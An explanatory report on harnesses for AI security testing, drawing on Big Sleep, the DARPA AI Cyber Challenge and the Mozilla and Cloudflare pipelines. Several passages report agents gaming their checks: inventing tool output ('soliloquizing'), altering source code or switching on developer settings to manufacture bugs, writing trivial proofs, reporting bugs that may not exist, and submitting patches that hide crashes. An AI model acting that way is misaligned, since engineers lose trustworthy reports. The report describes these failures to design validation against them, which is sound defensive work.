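# Harnesses and tools for AI security testing of an organisation's own systems

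## What a model needs before it can test an organisation's systems

Security testing is the search for weaknesses in software and networks before an attacker finds them. Organisations do it with automated tools, human experts and now large language models, which can read code, suggest how it might fail and write tests to check. A language model only takes in and produces text, so it needs other software, called a harness, to open a code repository, run a program or file a repair ticket. The harness's design affects what the model finds, how many of its reports are true and what damage it can do.

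A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to make a system do something its owner does not want, such as showing one customer's records to another. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in software. An exploit is a program or a series of actions that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

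Testers can look for weaknesses with static analysis, which examines code without running it, or with fuzzing, which runs a program repeatedly on machine-generated inputs, many of them malformed, and records which ones crash it. They can also run a penetration test, in which they attack a system as an intruder would, but with its owner's permission, to learn how far they could get. They often need an attack chain, which is several weaknesses used in sequence to reach a goal that none allows alone.

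A static tool can warn of an error that no real input would trigger. Black, Guttman and Okun (2021) point out in *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* that false alarms are rare when testers run the software. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, consider this precision a significant reason why fuzzing is much more widely used than static analysis. But fuzzers mostly detect crashes, so they usually miss flaws that don't cause one, such as a web page showing the wrong person's invoice.

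### Agents and harnesses

An agent is a model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists what the model leaves undefined: what it can observe, which actions it may take, where its notes go, how anyone checks its work and how a run recovers from an error. The harness has to define all of these.

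The word has no single agreed definition. Some writers keep "scaffold" for what engineers assemble before a run, such as instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the software that carries out the run. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, drop the distinction because the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents as it goes. They count eight components where Guo and colleagues count six. In what follows, a harness is the software around a model that gives it tasks, tools, context, memory, checks and limits, and "scaffold" in some sources means the same thing. (Fuzzing has an older use of the word, for the small program that feeds inputs to the code under test. That is something else.)

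Suppose a company runs a web service where staff submit travel expenses. Only the claimant and their manager should be able to see a claim. The developers added this permission check to the page that displays a claim but forgot to add it to the page that exports one.

1. The harness sends the model a task with its bounds: look for ways in which one employee could read another's claims. The agent may read one repository and may send requests to a staging environment, a separate copy of the service without real users or data. It has two made-up accounts, Ana and Ben.
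2. The model names a file that it wants to read, and the harness fetches it. The display page has a permission check. The model asks for the export page next.
3. The export code seems to confirm that a visitor has logged in, without confirming that the claim is theirs. This is only a hypothesis. The check might sit in some shared layer that every request passes through.
4. The model proposes a test: create a claim as Ana, then request its export as Ben. The harness compares the request with the permitted scope and runs it.
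5. An error comes back. That could look like a refusal, so the model repeats the request as Ana, the rightful owner, and gets the same error. The staging copy lacks the component that produces PDF files, and the test has shown nothing about permissions. The model tries the spreadsheet export instead, and Ben receives Ana's claim.
6. The model writes a report with the location of the fault, the steps and the result. The harness repeats the test on a fresh copy before any developer sees it.

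The finding still depends on who is meant to see each claim. If Ben worked in finance, and the company wanted finance staff to see every claim, the service would be behaving correctly. Black and colleagues suggest that reviewers of risky code ask whether the software requires authorisation "when it should", and a model cannot answer that from the code alone. A crash needs much less interpretation, which is one reason the early successes of AI security testing came from bugs that crash programs.

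### The parts of a harness

| Part | What it does for the expenses service | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Sends agents to the pages that handle claims before the page with the canteen menu | The budget goes on code that no attacker would care about |
| Organisational context | Supplies the rule on who may see a claim | The agent reports intended behaviour as a flaw, or takes a flaw for intended behaviour |
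| Tools | Fetch files, search code, send requests as Ana or Ben | The model guesses what the service does |
| Isolated place to run code | Keeps tests in a copy with no route to production | A test damages real data or reaches another company's system |
| Stored state | Keeps a list of pages read and tests tried | The agent loses early work and repeats it |
| Validation | Repeats the test on a fresh copy | Plausible but false reports reach developers |
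| Limits on scope | Reject requests to unlisted addresses or accounts | The agent follows a lead into a system that it has no permission to test |
| Logs | Record each request and response | Nobody can reconstruct what the agent touched |
| Links to ticketing and repair | Open one ticket with the team that owns the export page, then retest the fix | A confirmed flaw sits unrepaired, or arrives five times |

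Target selection builds on threat modelling, the established practice of writing down what a system does, who might attack it and how. Black and colleagues recommend it for deciding where tests should be most thorough. Stored state matters because every model has a context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, and a large codebase will not fit. Harnesses for big jobs therefore add orchestration, which splits the work among agents, stores their results and schedules what runs next. Splitting the work also helps when there are several hypotheses to test. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would weigh them in one run, but found this very inefficient and recommended separate runs.

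A model can write a convincing account of a test it never ran, so its need for real tools is easy to miss. *EnIGMA*, a 2025 paper on agents for security puzzles, calls this "soliloquizing". The model invents its environment's output and continues as if that output were real. Interactive tools such as a debugger substantially improved the agents' results on 390 puzzles. Evidence for validation should come from what the harness recorded, because the model's own summary is not enough.

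Gertler and colleagues show why an organisation needs both isolation and limits on scope. An agent in a perfectly sealed environment can still delete everything there if nothing restricts its actions, and approval rules don't help once a process has escaped the environment where they apply. Instructing the model to leave production systems alone is a weaker safeguard than either, because the model can fail to follow the instruction. Human testers work from written rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as detailed guidelines and constraints set before a test starts. A harness can enforce many of these rules in software by blocking forbidden requests.

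### Reading code and probing running systems

Source-code scanning means looking for vulnerabilities by reading code, and sometimes compiling and running fragments in isolation. Live testing means probing running systems, either in production or in a staging copy. They require different kinds of trust from the organisation.

For a scan, the harness needs the code and preferably a way to build it. Nothing in production has to change, so the main risks are a leak of the code and large numbers of bad reports. The scan first produces an argument that a particular input could reach a particular line of code and that nothing on the way would stop it. A proof of concept, which is a test that shows someone can trigger the suspected vulnerability, makes the argument much stronger. Even then, attackers may be unable to reach the flaw in the deployed service, perhaps because a firewall blocks the route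 to it.

A live test can start without the system's code, but it needs a network connection, usually some accounts, and permission from the owner of each system it may touch. It can cause an outage, alter records or stray into a supplier's network. It also gives direct evidence of how the system behaves as configured, such as Ana's claim arriving in Ben's account. Testing in staging lowers the risk but is less realistic, as the missing PDF component showed. A live test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, since the agent may never have reached a faulty page.

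### How tools came to matter: Big Sleep and the AI Cyber Challenge

Much of the present emphasis on tools comes from two projects from 2024 and 2025, which used models far less capable than today's.

Google's work began as Project Naptime. On Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2, language models had done badly at triggering memory errors in small programs. Google's Glazunov and Brand thought the format was unrealistically hard because a model had to read a whole file and answer at once, without being able to write out its reasoning or test its answer. They gave models room to reason, a code browser, a scripting tool, a debugger and a reporting tool that triggered an automatic check. On the benchmark's buffer-overflow tests, where a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 in Meta's results to the maximum of 1.00.

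Most of that gain came from the tools, and some came from the extra attempts. Twenty attempts in the original format scored only 0.20, while a single attempt with the tools scored 0.71. The tools barely helped the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.19 without them and 0.21 with them over twenty attempts. Smaller models had trouble making the necessary tool calls in sequence. They also did worse when the task description was vague. Adding one sentence that told the model to find and exploit a vulnerability raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

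Naptime became Big Sleep, a collaboration with Google DeepMind, and moved on to real software. Google Project Zero (2024) gave the agent recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database engine, and asked it to look for related problems that the developers might not have fixed. This is easier than searching with no starting point. In the successful run, the agent formed a hypothesis, but its test failed because it needed an extension missing from that build. The agent found a substitute, triggered a crash slightly different from the one it was trying to cause, then accurately explained the cause. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they learned of it, before it reached an official release.

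The team then spent 150 CPU-hours trying to rediscover the bug by fuzzing, without success. This is weaker evidence of the model's advantage over fuzzing than it seems. Earlier fuzzing had missed the bug because one configuration left out the relevant component and another contained an older version of the code. The agent's build also had extra internal checks switched on, which turned the error into a visible crash. The team thought a fuzzer made for the specific target would probably be at least as effective.

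The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, to build systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA also counted 18 real flaws beyond the planted ones. A later analysis, *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), puts that figure at 25. All seven teams agreed to release their systems as open source.

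The scoring rewarded work that would save a developer time. A patch earned up to six points, and a proof that the flaw existed earned up to two. Correctly linking the proof, the patch and any related warning could add seven more, and a wrong link could subtract seven.

Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the code and the contest database, attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for the runner-up, largely because its system kept working throughout. Two strong rivals stopped scoring partway through, probably after a project whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. Some systems also lost points because they ran each test only once, so they threw away valid proofs of a flaw that caused a crash only on the second run. Several systems mistook some of five separate flaws in one function for duplicates and discarded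 them.

The language models made a difference, since six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that ordinary parallel fuzzing missed in the analysts' laboratory runs. But fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws when it was set up to run reliably. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system applying standard techniques reliably could have finished in the top three.

Patches can pass every automatic test and still be wrong, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to automate repair. Two simpler agents wrote fixes, and expert reviewers checked the ones that passed all the tests. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code, a general coding agent, and 26 of 57 from a minimal patching agent. Some of these patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Two of the more accurate contest systems still got 16% and 21% of their patches wrong.

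### Restricted models and public harnesses in 2026

By 2026 models had improved enough that access to them became a separate issue. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme that gave selected defenders access to it. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic did not plan to make this model generally available, and said it needed better safeguards against misuse before it could release models of that class to everyone. In June it added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it began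 moving members into a wider scheme for verified security professionals, which also covers newer models.

Glasswing partners had tools as well as a model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May lists those that the company and its partners had been using: reusable instructions, a threat-model builder, and a harness that maps a codebase, starts several scanning agents, sorts their findings and writes reports. Anthropic offered these tools to qualifying customers for use with its public models. When Anthropic scanned open-source projects, staff or outside security firms vetted some of the findings by reproducing the flaw, reassessing its severity and looking for existing fixes before writing to the maintainers. Anthropic sent another 1,129 findings unvetted because maintainers had asked for them that way. Results credited to Mythos Preview may therefore be partly due to the tools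 and reviewers, which other organisations can have without access to that restricted model.

In a July 2026 update on harnesses, Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), wrote that mid-tier models in a capable harness can achieve results comparable to those of the most advanced models. It concluded that organisations do not need the most advanced models to defend themselves effectively. It defined a harness as the planning, tool use, checking of outputs and coordination of agents around one or more models. Its examples ranged from Microsoft's MDASH, which has more than 100 specialised agents, to OpenHack, an open-source project from the security firm Hadrian.

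The agency cited results on CyberGym, a security benchmark, but gave no figures. It had consulted Anthropic, Cisco, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which are on its list of harness makers. The general idea has some support from ordinary programming. Gertler and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of 50 tasks in one harness and 12% in another, a difference of only five tasks. In GPT-3.5 Turbo's tests with Naptime, however, a good set of tools could not make up for a weak model. Neither result establishes how far today's mid-tier models can close the gap.

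The Australian update warns that a harness that finds and patches vulnerabilities can also exploit them, and that cheaper tools help unskilled attackers too. The agency expects defenders to have the advantage only if they adopt such tools at least as quickly as attackers do and have the staff and procedures to verify the findings and fix the flaws.

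## Mozilla: a harness built on Firefox's existing test systems

Mozilla, the non-profit that develops the Firefox browser, spent a few years asking language models to read its code and find vulnerabilities before it had much success. Its engineers gave high-risk parts of Firefox to models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The results showed some promise but included too many false positives for the method to be used at scale, according to Mozilla's May 2026 post *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mozilla was also getting reports from outsiders who had pasted Firefox code into chatbots. Such a report takes almost no effort to produce and looks plausible, but an engineer has to spend a lot of time and effort establishing that it is wrong.

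### The first batch of crashes

In February 2026 Anthropic sent Mozilla better reports. Anthropic's researchers had wanted a harder test than the CyberGym benchmark, so they collected old Firefox vulnerabilities and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce them. It reproduced a high percentage, but some of the vulnerabilities might have been in its training data. The researchers therefore had it look for unknown vulnerabilities in the current version of Firefox, starting with the JavaScript engine, which runs programs contained in web pages.

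*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that grew to nearly 6,000 files and 112 reports. After twenty minutes, the model reported a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed, which may let an attacker put other data there. Three researchers confirmed the error by hand. By the time they had filed the report, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the engine. Mozilla asked for everything in bulk, including crashes that Anthropic wasn't sure mattered for security.

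Of these, 22 were security vulnerabilities. The Hacker News (2026) lists 14 as high severity, seven as moderate and one as low, and dates the two-week search to January, whereas Anthropic counts the vulnerabilities under February. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* describes the other 90 reports as bugs too, most of which Mozilla fixed. Some were failures of the browser's internal checks, which fuzzers also tend to find, and others were logic errors that fuzzers had missed. The reports came with small test cases, so Mozilla's engineers could quickly reproduce each problem, and they began landing fixes within hours.

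### From a target file to a released fix

Mozilla then built its own harness, starting with small experiments in which Opus 4.6 looked for sandbox escapes. Firefox runs each website in a sandboxed process with few privileges, so an attacker who takes over that process still has to break out into the privileged parent process that controls the browser. Fuzzers are known to be poor at finding such escapes. Mozilla's engineers watched the first runs live, adjusted the instructions until they worked well, and then started many runs in parallel.

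Firefox has tens of thousands of files, too many to hand to one agent. A model first gives each file rough scores for how likely it is to contain a memory error and how easily a web page could reach it. Mozilla combines these scores with records of earlier runs, such as whether a file has already had a lot of attention or keeps producing duplicates. This step is much simpler than people expect, according to *How Mozilla Fixed 500 Security Bugs with Claude Mythos* (Vo, 2026), an account of an interview with the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead.

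Each chosen file goes to an agent on its own temporary virtual machine, which has a copy of the Firefox source code but cannot publish changes to it. Mozilla tells the agent that the file contains a security bug, although nobody yet knows whether it does, and asks for a test case. The agent works out how a web page could reach the suspect code, writes such a page and opens it in a special build of Firefox. That build includes AddressSanitizer, a memory checker that reports when the program reads or writes memory it should not. If the checker reports nothing, the agent changes the page and tries again.

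One 15-year-old bug involved the legend element, which labels a group of fields in a web form. Triggering the bug required an unusual combination of conditions in distant parts of the browser. The agent succeeded on its fourteenth attempt.

A separate verifier agent then checks how the first agent produced the crash. The harness writes the findings to an internal database and destroys the machine. Mozilla removes duplicates of known bugs, triages the rest and tracks each one until a fix ships. A patching agent can propose the fix, after which the harness rebuilds Firefox and reruns the original page. If the crash no longer occurs, the patch has fixed that test case, though perhaps not the underlying mistake. Grinstead described a case in which the proposed patch correctly fixed the code it changed, but an experienced engineer recognised the same problem in several related places and wrote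 a broader fix. Every patch still goes through Mozilla's usual human review, which can catch faulty patches that pass every automatic test. The AI Cyber Challenge analysis found some patches of this kind.

### Why fuzzing infrastructure helped

Fuzzing a browser requires much of the same infrastructure as this pipeline: builds with a memory checker, a way to load generated pages and detect crashes, many machines, and a procedure for sorting the results and sending them to the right engineers. Mozilla had spent years building all of this, so it could replace the fuzzer's input generator with the agent and keep most of the rest.

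Mozilla's posts don't quantify the saving, but *How Claude Mythos found a 15-year-old bug in Mozilla Firefox*, the Lenny's Newsletter page for the same interview, lists earlier investment in fuzzing and test tooling as the reason some teams are far ahead. A company without such systems can still start with Grinstead's simplest version, a general coding agent with one prompt, and Mozilla has released some of its Firefox auditing tools as open source. Mozilla says that a harness may be reusable across projects, but that the full pipeline has to fit each project's code, tools and habits, and that its own took many rounds of changes with the engineers receiving the bugs.

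### What a crash proves

When a model reads code and reports a vulnerability, its argument is the only evidence. A second model reviewing that argument may repeat a mistake the first made about code elsewhere in the program. AddressSanitizer detects memory errors while the program runs, so its result does not depend on how persuasive the report is. An engineer can rerun the test page and see the same error.

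The check also improves the search, because the agent has to keep working after a failed test. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, Grinstead calls the pipeline extremely reliable at filtering out false positives, provided success is clearly defined. Memory errors meet that condition, because the agent succeeds only if it triggers the checker.

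A crash can still be misleading if the agent has changed the conditions of the test. Some agents altered the source code to create a vulnerability, and others switched on developer-only settings. Mozilla cannot forbid all code changes, because a test of a sandbox escape assumes that the attacker already controls the sandboxed process, so the agent may rewrite code that runs only there. One accepted test also changed Firefox's colour picker to imitate a user's choice that could not otherwise be automated. The verifier has to decide whether each change represents something a real attacker or user could do.

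Grinstead counted fewer than 15 false positives in total, mostly from such changed conditions, and the team updated the harness after each. Compared with the 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 alone, that would be a false-report rate of about 5% at most. This very low rate applies to a kind of bug that is unusually easy to confirm. One published finding was that a compromised website process could send any wallpaper image to the parent process for decoding. That is dangerous only if the image decoder also has a flaw, and recognising the danger requires working out which inputs each process should trust. A memory checker can't help with that, or with the expenses service that gave Ben a copy of Ana's claim.

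### The 271 and the 423

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, from April 2026, announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger a high-rated flaw. A moderate flaw would be rated high if it didn't require unusual and complicated steps from the victim. A low-rated flaw, such as a crash that exposes nothing, is far from harming anyone. Mozilla reserves a fourth rating, critical, for high-severity flaws that are already public or that attackers are already using.

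Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026 and around 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

| Origin of the April fixes | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same pipeline | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |

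Each of the last three figures is a third of 111, because Mozilla says only that those bugs split roughly into thirds. Even without Mythos Preview, April would have been a busy month by 2025 standards. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and others triaged bugs, tested fixes and managed releases. An organisation that copied the search without the people to do this work would mostly get a long list of unfixed bugs.

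The number of CVEs, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities, is very different from the number of bugs found. Mozilla used to group bugs found by its own staff under shared CVEs, and Firefox 150 had three such groups containing 316 bugs, including the 271. Counting CVEs would therefore have given 22 for Opus 4.6 and at most three for Mythos Preview. Mozilla has since begun publishing a separate advisory for each memory bug it finds itself, so a rise in advisories during 2026 may partly reflect the new policy. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, because vendors do not have to assign CVEs to bugs they find internally.

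### How much was the model?

The increase from 22 bugs to 271 can't be credited to the newer Claude model alone, because the harness, the people and the period also changed. Anthropic's researchers ran the first search from outside Mozilla in two weeks. Mozilla's engineers ran the second with a pipeline they had been tuning for some time, on a codebase they knew well, and with many more colleagues ready to deal with the results.

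Opus 4.6 could find more than those 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla's own early runs with the model found what Mozilla called "an impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities, and its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) mentions dozens of additional finds after Anthropic's first batch. Mythos Preview may have been at a disadvantage because it searched after Opus 4.6 had already found some of the easier bugs.

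Mozilla attributes the change to better models and better techniques for using them. *Could Mozilla Security Hot Air Fill Mythos Sails?*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, objects that the announcement then credits all 271 bugs to the model. The objection is fair, but the post has no more evidence for its own suggestion that the harness could account for the whole difference. Grinstead, who watched both the model and the harness improve, estimates that they deserve roughly equal credit. To measure the model's share, Mozilla would have to run both models in the same harness, on the same version of Firefox and with the same budget. The April figures aren't enough, because they don't show how much computing time each model received.

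Once the pipeline was in place, Mozilla found it "trivial to swap in different models", because the machines, the checks and the route to a fix stayed the same. In its experience, a better model finds more potential bugs, writes better test cases and explains the faults more clearly. Mozilla had already found serious bugs with publicly available models, and it could start using Mythos Preview as soon as it had access. So an organisation waiting for a restricted model could build most of what it needs in the meantime, and fix real bugs as it does so.

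### Severe bugs and working attacks

Mozilla's staff give a bug a high rating when AddressSanitizer reports certain kinds of memory error, on the assumption that someone could exploit any of them with enough effort. They generally don't write exploits to check, so a high rating does not mean that Mozilla has seen a working attack. This approach avoids dismissing a dangerous bug by mistake and leaves more time for finding and fixing others.

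A single high-severity bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the JavaScript engine controls only one sandboxed process belonging to one site, and normally has to chain the flaw with others to get further. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could write exploits for the bugs from its first batch. In several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000, the model produced a working exploit in only two cases. Both depended on a test environment from which the researchers had removed the sandbox and some other protections.

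The harness's logs also gave Mozilla evidence that one of its defences was working, at least against this model. In earlier years, outside researchers had escaped the sandbox through prototype pollution. JavaScript objects inherit properties from shared templates called prototypes, and an attacker who can alter a prototype in the parent process may change how privileged code behaves. Mozilla froze these prototypes by default instead of repairing each case. The logs later showed many attempts by the model to escape this way, all of which the change had blocked. A scan that reports only confirmed bugs would not have recorded these failed attempts.

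By October, turning a bug into an attack looked easier. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports experiments by the research group Epoch AI with GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. The model compromised six recent Firefox releases by working backwards from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Mozilla's assumption that any of these bugs might be exploitable now seems prudent, and a published fix offers users little protection until they receive the update. Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September, which should shorten the delay between publishing a fix and shipping it.

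### Scanning new code

In April Mozilla wrote that the defects in Firefox are finite and that "we can finally find them all". Its more cautious May post said that it had not yet done so. In November OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities and suggested fixes for them (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Either Mozilla's scans had missed many bugs or developers had introduced new ones since, and probably both.

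Mozilla plans to catch new bugs by scanning each patch as it enters the codebase. In its May post, it said it would do this in the near future and expected it to work at least as well as scanning file by file. In June, Grinstead talked about using a similar scoring method on commits (individual sets of code changes). But neither Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) nor the November newsletter mentions patch scanning. In the November newsletter, Mozilla says only that it continues to use frontier models to find and fix security bugs.

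## Cloudflare: one pipeline for 128 code repositories

Mozilla scans one program, and a memory checker can confirm most of what its agents find. Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for millions of applications, has code in Rust, Go, C, Lua, TypeScript and Python spread over many repositories. A mistake in one repository may be harmless until code in another passes input from the internet to the faulty code.

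Cloudflare had early access to Claude Mythos Preview as a member of Project Glasswing. It first described its harness in May, in *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), and gave a longer account in June, in *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026). The figures are Cloudflare's own, and the company sells security products. In another June post, it described defences against models like Mythos and said its customers could already use all of them. In September, Cloudflare began offering selected customers a service built on the harness, as Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues explain in *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense*.

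### Why one coding agent covered so little

Cloudflare's engineers started in 2025 by asking a general coding agent to find vulnerabilities in a repository. The agent produced findings but examined very little of the code. Cloudflare roughly estimates that one session on a repository of 100,000 lines usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of the places an attacker might try.

Coding agents are designed for adding a feature or fixing a bug. They read a lot of code and pursue one hypothesis at a time. A security researcher instead asks thousands of narrow questions, such as whether a visitor's input to this function could end up in a command that the server runs. When the agent's context window fills up, the agent compresses the earlier part of the session to make room, and may lose track of a flaw it found an hour before.

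A coding agent can start subagents to work in parallel, which Cloudflare considers a good first step. But the company wanted hundreds of investigations that could outlast a session, resume after a crash and inform later runs. That required stored state and orchestration, which a better prompt could not supply. Cloudflare still thinks a coding agent works well for a researcher who already has a lead and wants a second opinion.

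### From 450 lines of instructions to two systems

The first working version was a skill, which is a reusable set of instructions for a coding agent. It was about 450 lines long. Engineers ran it on one repository and adjusted the wording until it found real bugs. The skill had three agents describe the software's architecture, then assigned one hunter agent to each class of attack. Other agents tried to disprove the hunters' findings. The findings they couldn't disprove went into a report, and a fresh agent compared each one with the source code before submission.

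A single run found only about half the bugs that several runs found together, and mostly the simpler ones. A dropped connection could waste hours of work. A session on one repository also didn't cover the other programs that used its code. The engineers gave each phase its own agent, connected all the agents to a shared database and added an orchestrator to schedule the work. They kept most of the prompts' content. They had a scanner for 128 repositories about six weeks after the first run of the skill.

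Cloudflare has published the skill as *security-audit-skill*, and its README defines three verdicts. A confirmed finding needs a complete trace through the source code and an observed result, while a rejected one has been disproved. The third verdict, "needs validation", is for a finding that depends on one unresolved fact. The agent has to state that fact and may not assign a severity. In the expenses example, the failed PDF export would get this verdict, because the test showed neither a flaw nor a working permission check.

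Cloudflare advises other teams to start with only the recon, hunt and validate stages and a database. They can add tracing between repositories once they have more than one important repository, and a deduplication agent once duplicates become a serious nuisance.

Cloudflare's own pipeline now has two parts. The discovery system searches for flaws. The validation system collects findings from the discovery system and other harnesses, identifies which ones matter and drafts fixes.

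| Stage | What it takes in | What it puts out | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discovery system** | | | |
| Recon | A repository | A description of its architecture, entry points and trust boundaries, with the first hunting tasks | Agents that wander through the code |
| Hunt | One class of attack and one area of code | Candidate flaws, each with a test and a draft patch | A shallow look at everything |
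| Validate | A candidate flaw | A decision to keep it, reject it or have someone reproduce it | Invented evidence and bad reasoning |
| Gapfill | A grid of code areas and attack classes | New tasks for thinly tested cells | Models that keep returning to the kinds of flaw they have already found |
| Dedup | Overlapping findings | One record for each root cause | Inflated counts |
| Trace | A confirmed flaw in shared code | New tasks in each repository that uses the code | Flaws that appear only where programs meet |
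| Feedback | Rejected findings, shallow runs and repeated misses | Better instructions for tasks still in the queue | The same mistakes in later tasks |
| Report | Validated records | A readable report | Findings scattered across agents' notes |
| **Validation system** | | | |
| Dedup | Findings from all harnesses, and existing tickets | New records, or old ones reopened | A second ticket for a known bug |
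| Judgment | A finding, with information about the live service | A priority and an owner | Urgent tickets for code that attackers can't reach |
| Fixing | A draft patch and its test | A code change for a person to review | Patches that fail or break something else |

The discovery system works as a loop because gapfill, trace and feedback create more work for the hunters while a scan is running. A flaw found late in a run still goes through validation and can lead to searches in other repositories. Cloudflare has changed individual stages. In May a model wrote the final report and corrected its formatting errors, but by June an ordinary script produced the report.

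### Narrow tasks and saved results

The recon agents write the threat model for each repository. They can choose from about ten built-in attack classes, such as injection and memory corruption, and add others that suit the code. Each hunter then gets one attack class, one area of the code, the architecture document and a note of what earlier hunters covered in that area. Cloudflare found that a model told simply to find vulnerabilities in a repository tended to wander, but worked more like a researcher when given a narrow question.

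If a hunter finds something suspicious outside its task, it can start a second hunter to investigate and continue with its own task. About 9% of tasks across all repositories begin this way, though the share ranges from almost none to about a fifth depending on the model.

Small tasks let Cloudflare keep each agent's context below 25% of its window. Every stage writes its results to one database, labelled by run, repository and stage. Each finding is saved immediately, so a crash loses only the task in progress. Cloudflare advises building this storage before running many agents in parallel.

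A model provider's server sometimes returned an error message as ordinary text with a success code. The orchestrator would have recorded the task as finished, with no vulnerabilities found. Cloudflare's software now checks what the response contains. It also treats any hunter that finds nothing as suspect and runs the task again.

Repeating searches that found nothing catches broken runs, but it also gives a model another chance to report a bug in code that may have none. Cloudflare has observed that models asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, usually hedged with words such as "possibly". The company tunes its hunters to report too much, because an attacker might combine several minor flaws. The later stages therefore have to remove many weak claims.

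Hunting uses most of the computing budget. Each further gapfill pass uses about half as much computing as the first hunt, so engineers can decide how much extra coverage they want. They limit the number of tasks for each repository and run between 50 and 200 workers, using more computing where the scans are finding bugs. A full scan of a complex repository takes hours, and the longest took just over 14. Cloudflare runs these scans periodically and recommends smaller, cheaper harnesses for checking each code change.

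### The tools agents requested and the one they never used

Quality improved most when Cloudflare gave hunters an isolated place to compile pieces of code and try to crash them. Some errors, especially in C, depend on how the compiler treats code whose behaviour the language does not define, and reading the source is often not enough to predict the result.

Agents often lacked something they needed, such as a particular build environment or a production configuration file. Cloudflare gave them a wishlist for describing what was missing. When someone supplies the item, the system can rerun the task that prompted the request. Agents have written to the list 25,472 times across the 128 repositories, an average of 199 per repository. One agent requested a FreeBSD virtual machine to test a proof of concept from start to finish.

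The wishlist became the most-used tool in the system. Cloudflare doesn't count how many requests were repeats or how many it fulfilled, so the total number of requests mainly shows how often agents found the standard environment insufficient. A wishlist is still an easy way for an organisation building a harness to learn which tools are missing. Without it, an agent that couldn't run its test might drop a real flaw or report a flaw without proof.

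Cloudflare also connected Semgrep, an established static analyser that searches code for risky patterns. In a month of runs, the hunters never used Semgrep, and instead read and ran the code themselves. Cloudflare concluded that others should not add static analysis early.

That advice may be too broad. The hunters could choose whether to call Semgrep, and their choice is weak evidence of what it would have found. A harness can also run static analysis itself and pass the results to the model. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes a system that uses static analysis to break a repository into smaller units before models look for attacks. Cloudflare's tracing stage likewise depends on an index of functions and a map of which programs use which libraries, and ordinary software can produce both.

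### Attempts to disprove a finding

Some of Cloudflare's agents altered the source code to create a bug they could report, as some of Mozilla's had done. Others wrote tests that proved something trivial, for example, that a function for running commands runs commands.

Before filing a finding, a hunter must therefore specify who the attacker is and which security boundary the flaw lets them cross. This eliminates claims such as "someone who can write to the database can write to the database". The hunter must also supply a test that demonstrates the flaw in the unmodified code. Cloudflare treats a finding with no working proof as false.

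Ordinary code first checks that the files cited in a finding exist and that the test and draft patch are well formed. An isolated agent then tries to disprove the finding. This agent can't submit findings of its own, so it can't replace a weak claim with a different one. Later, in the validation system, a different model from the one that ran the search judges the remaining findings again.

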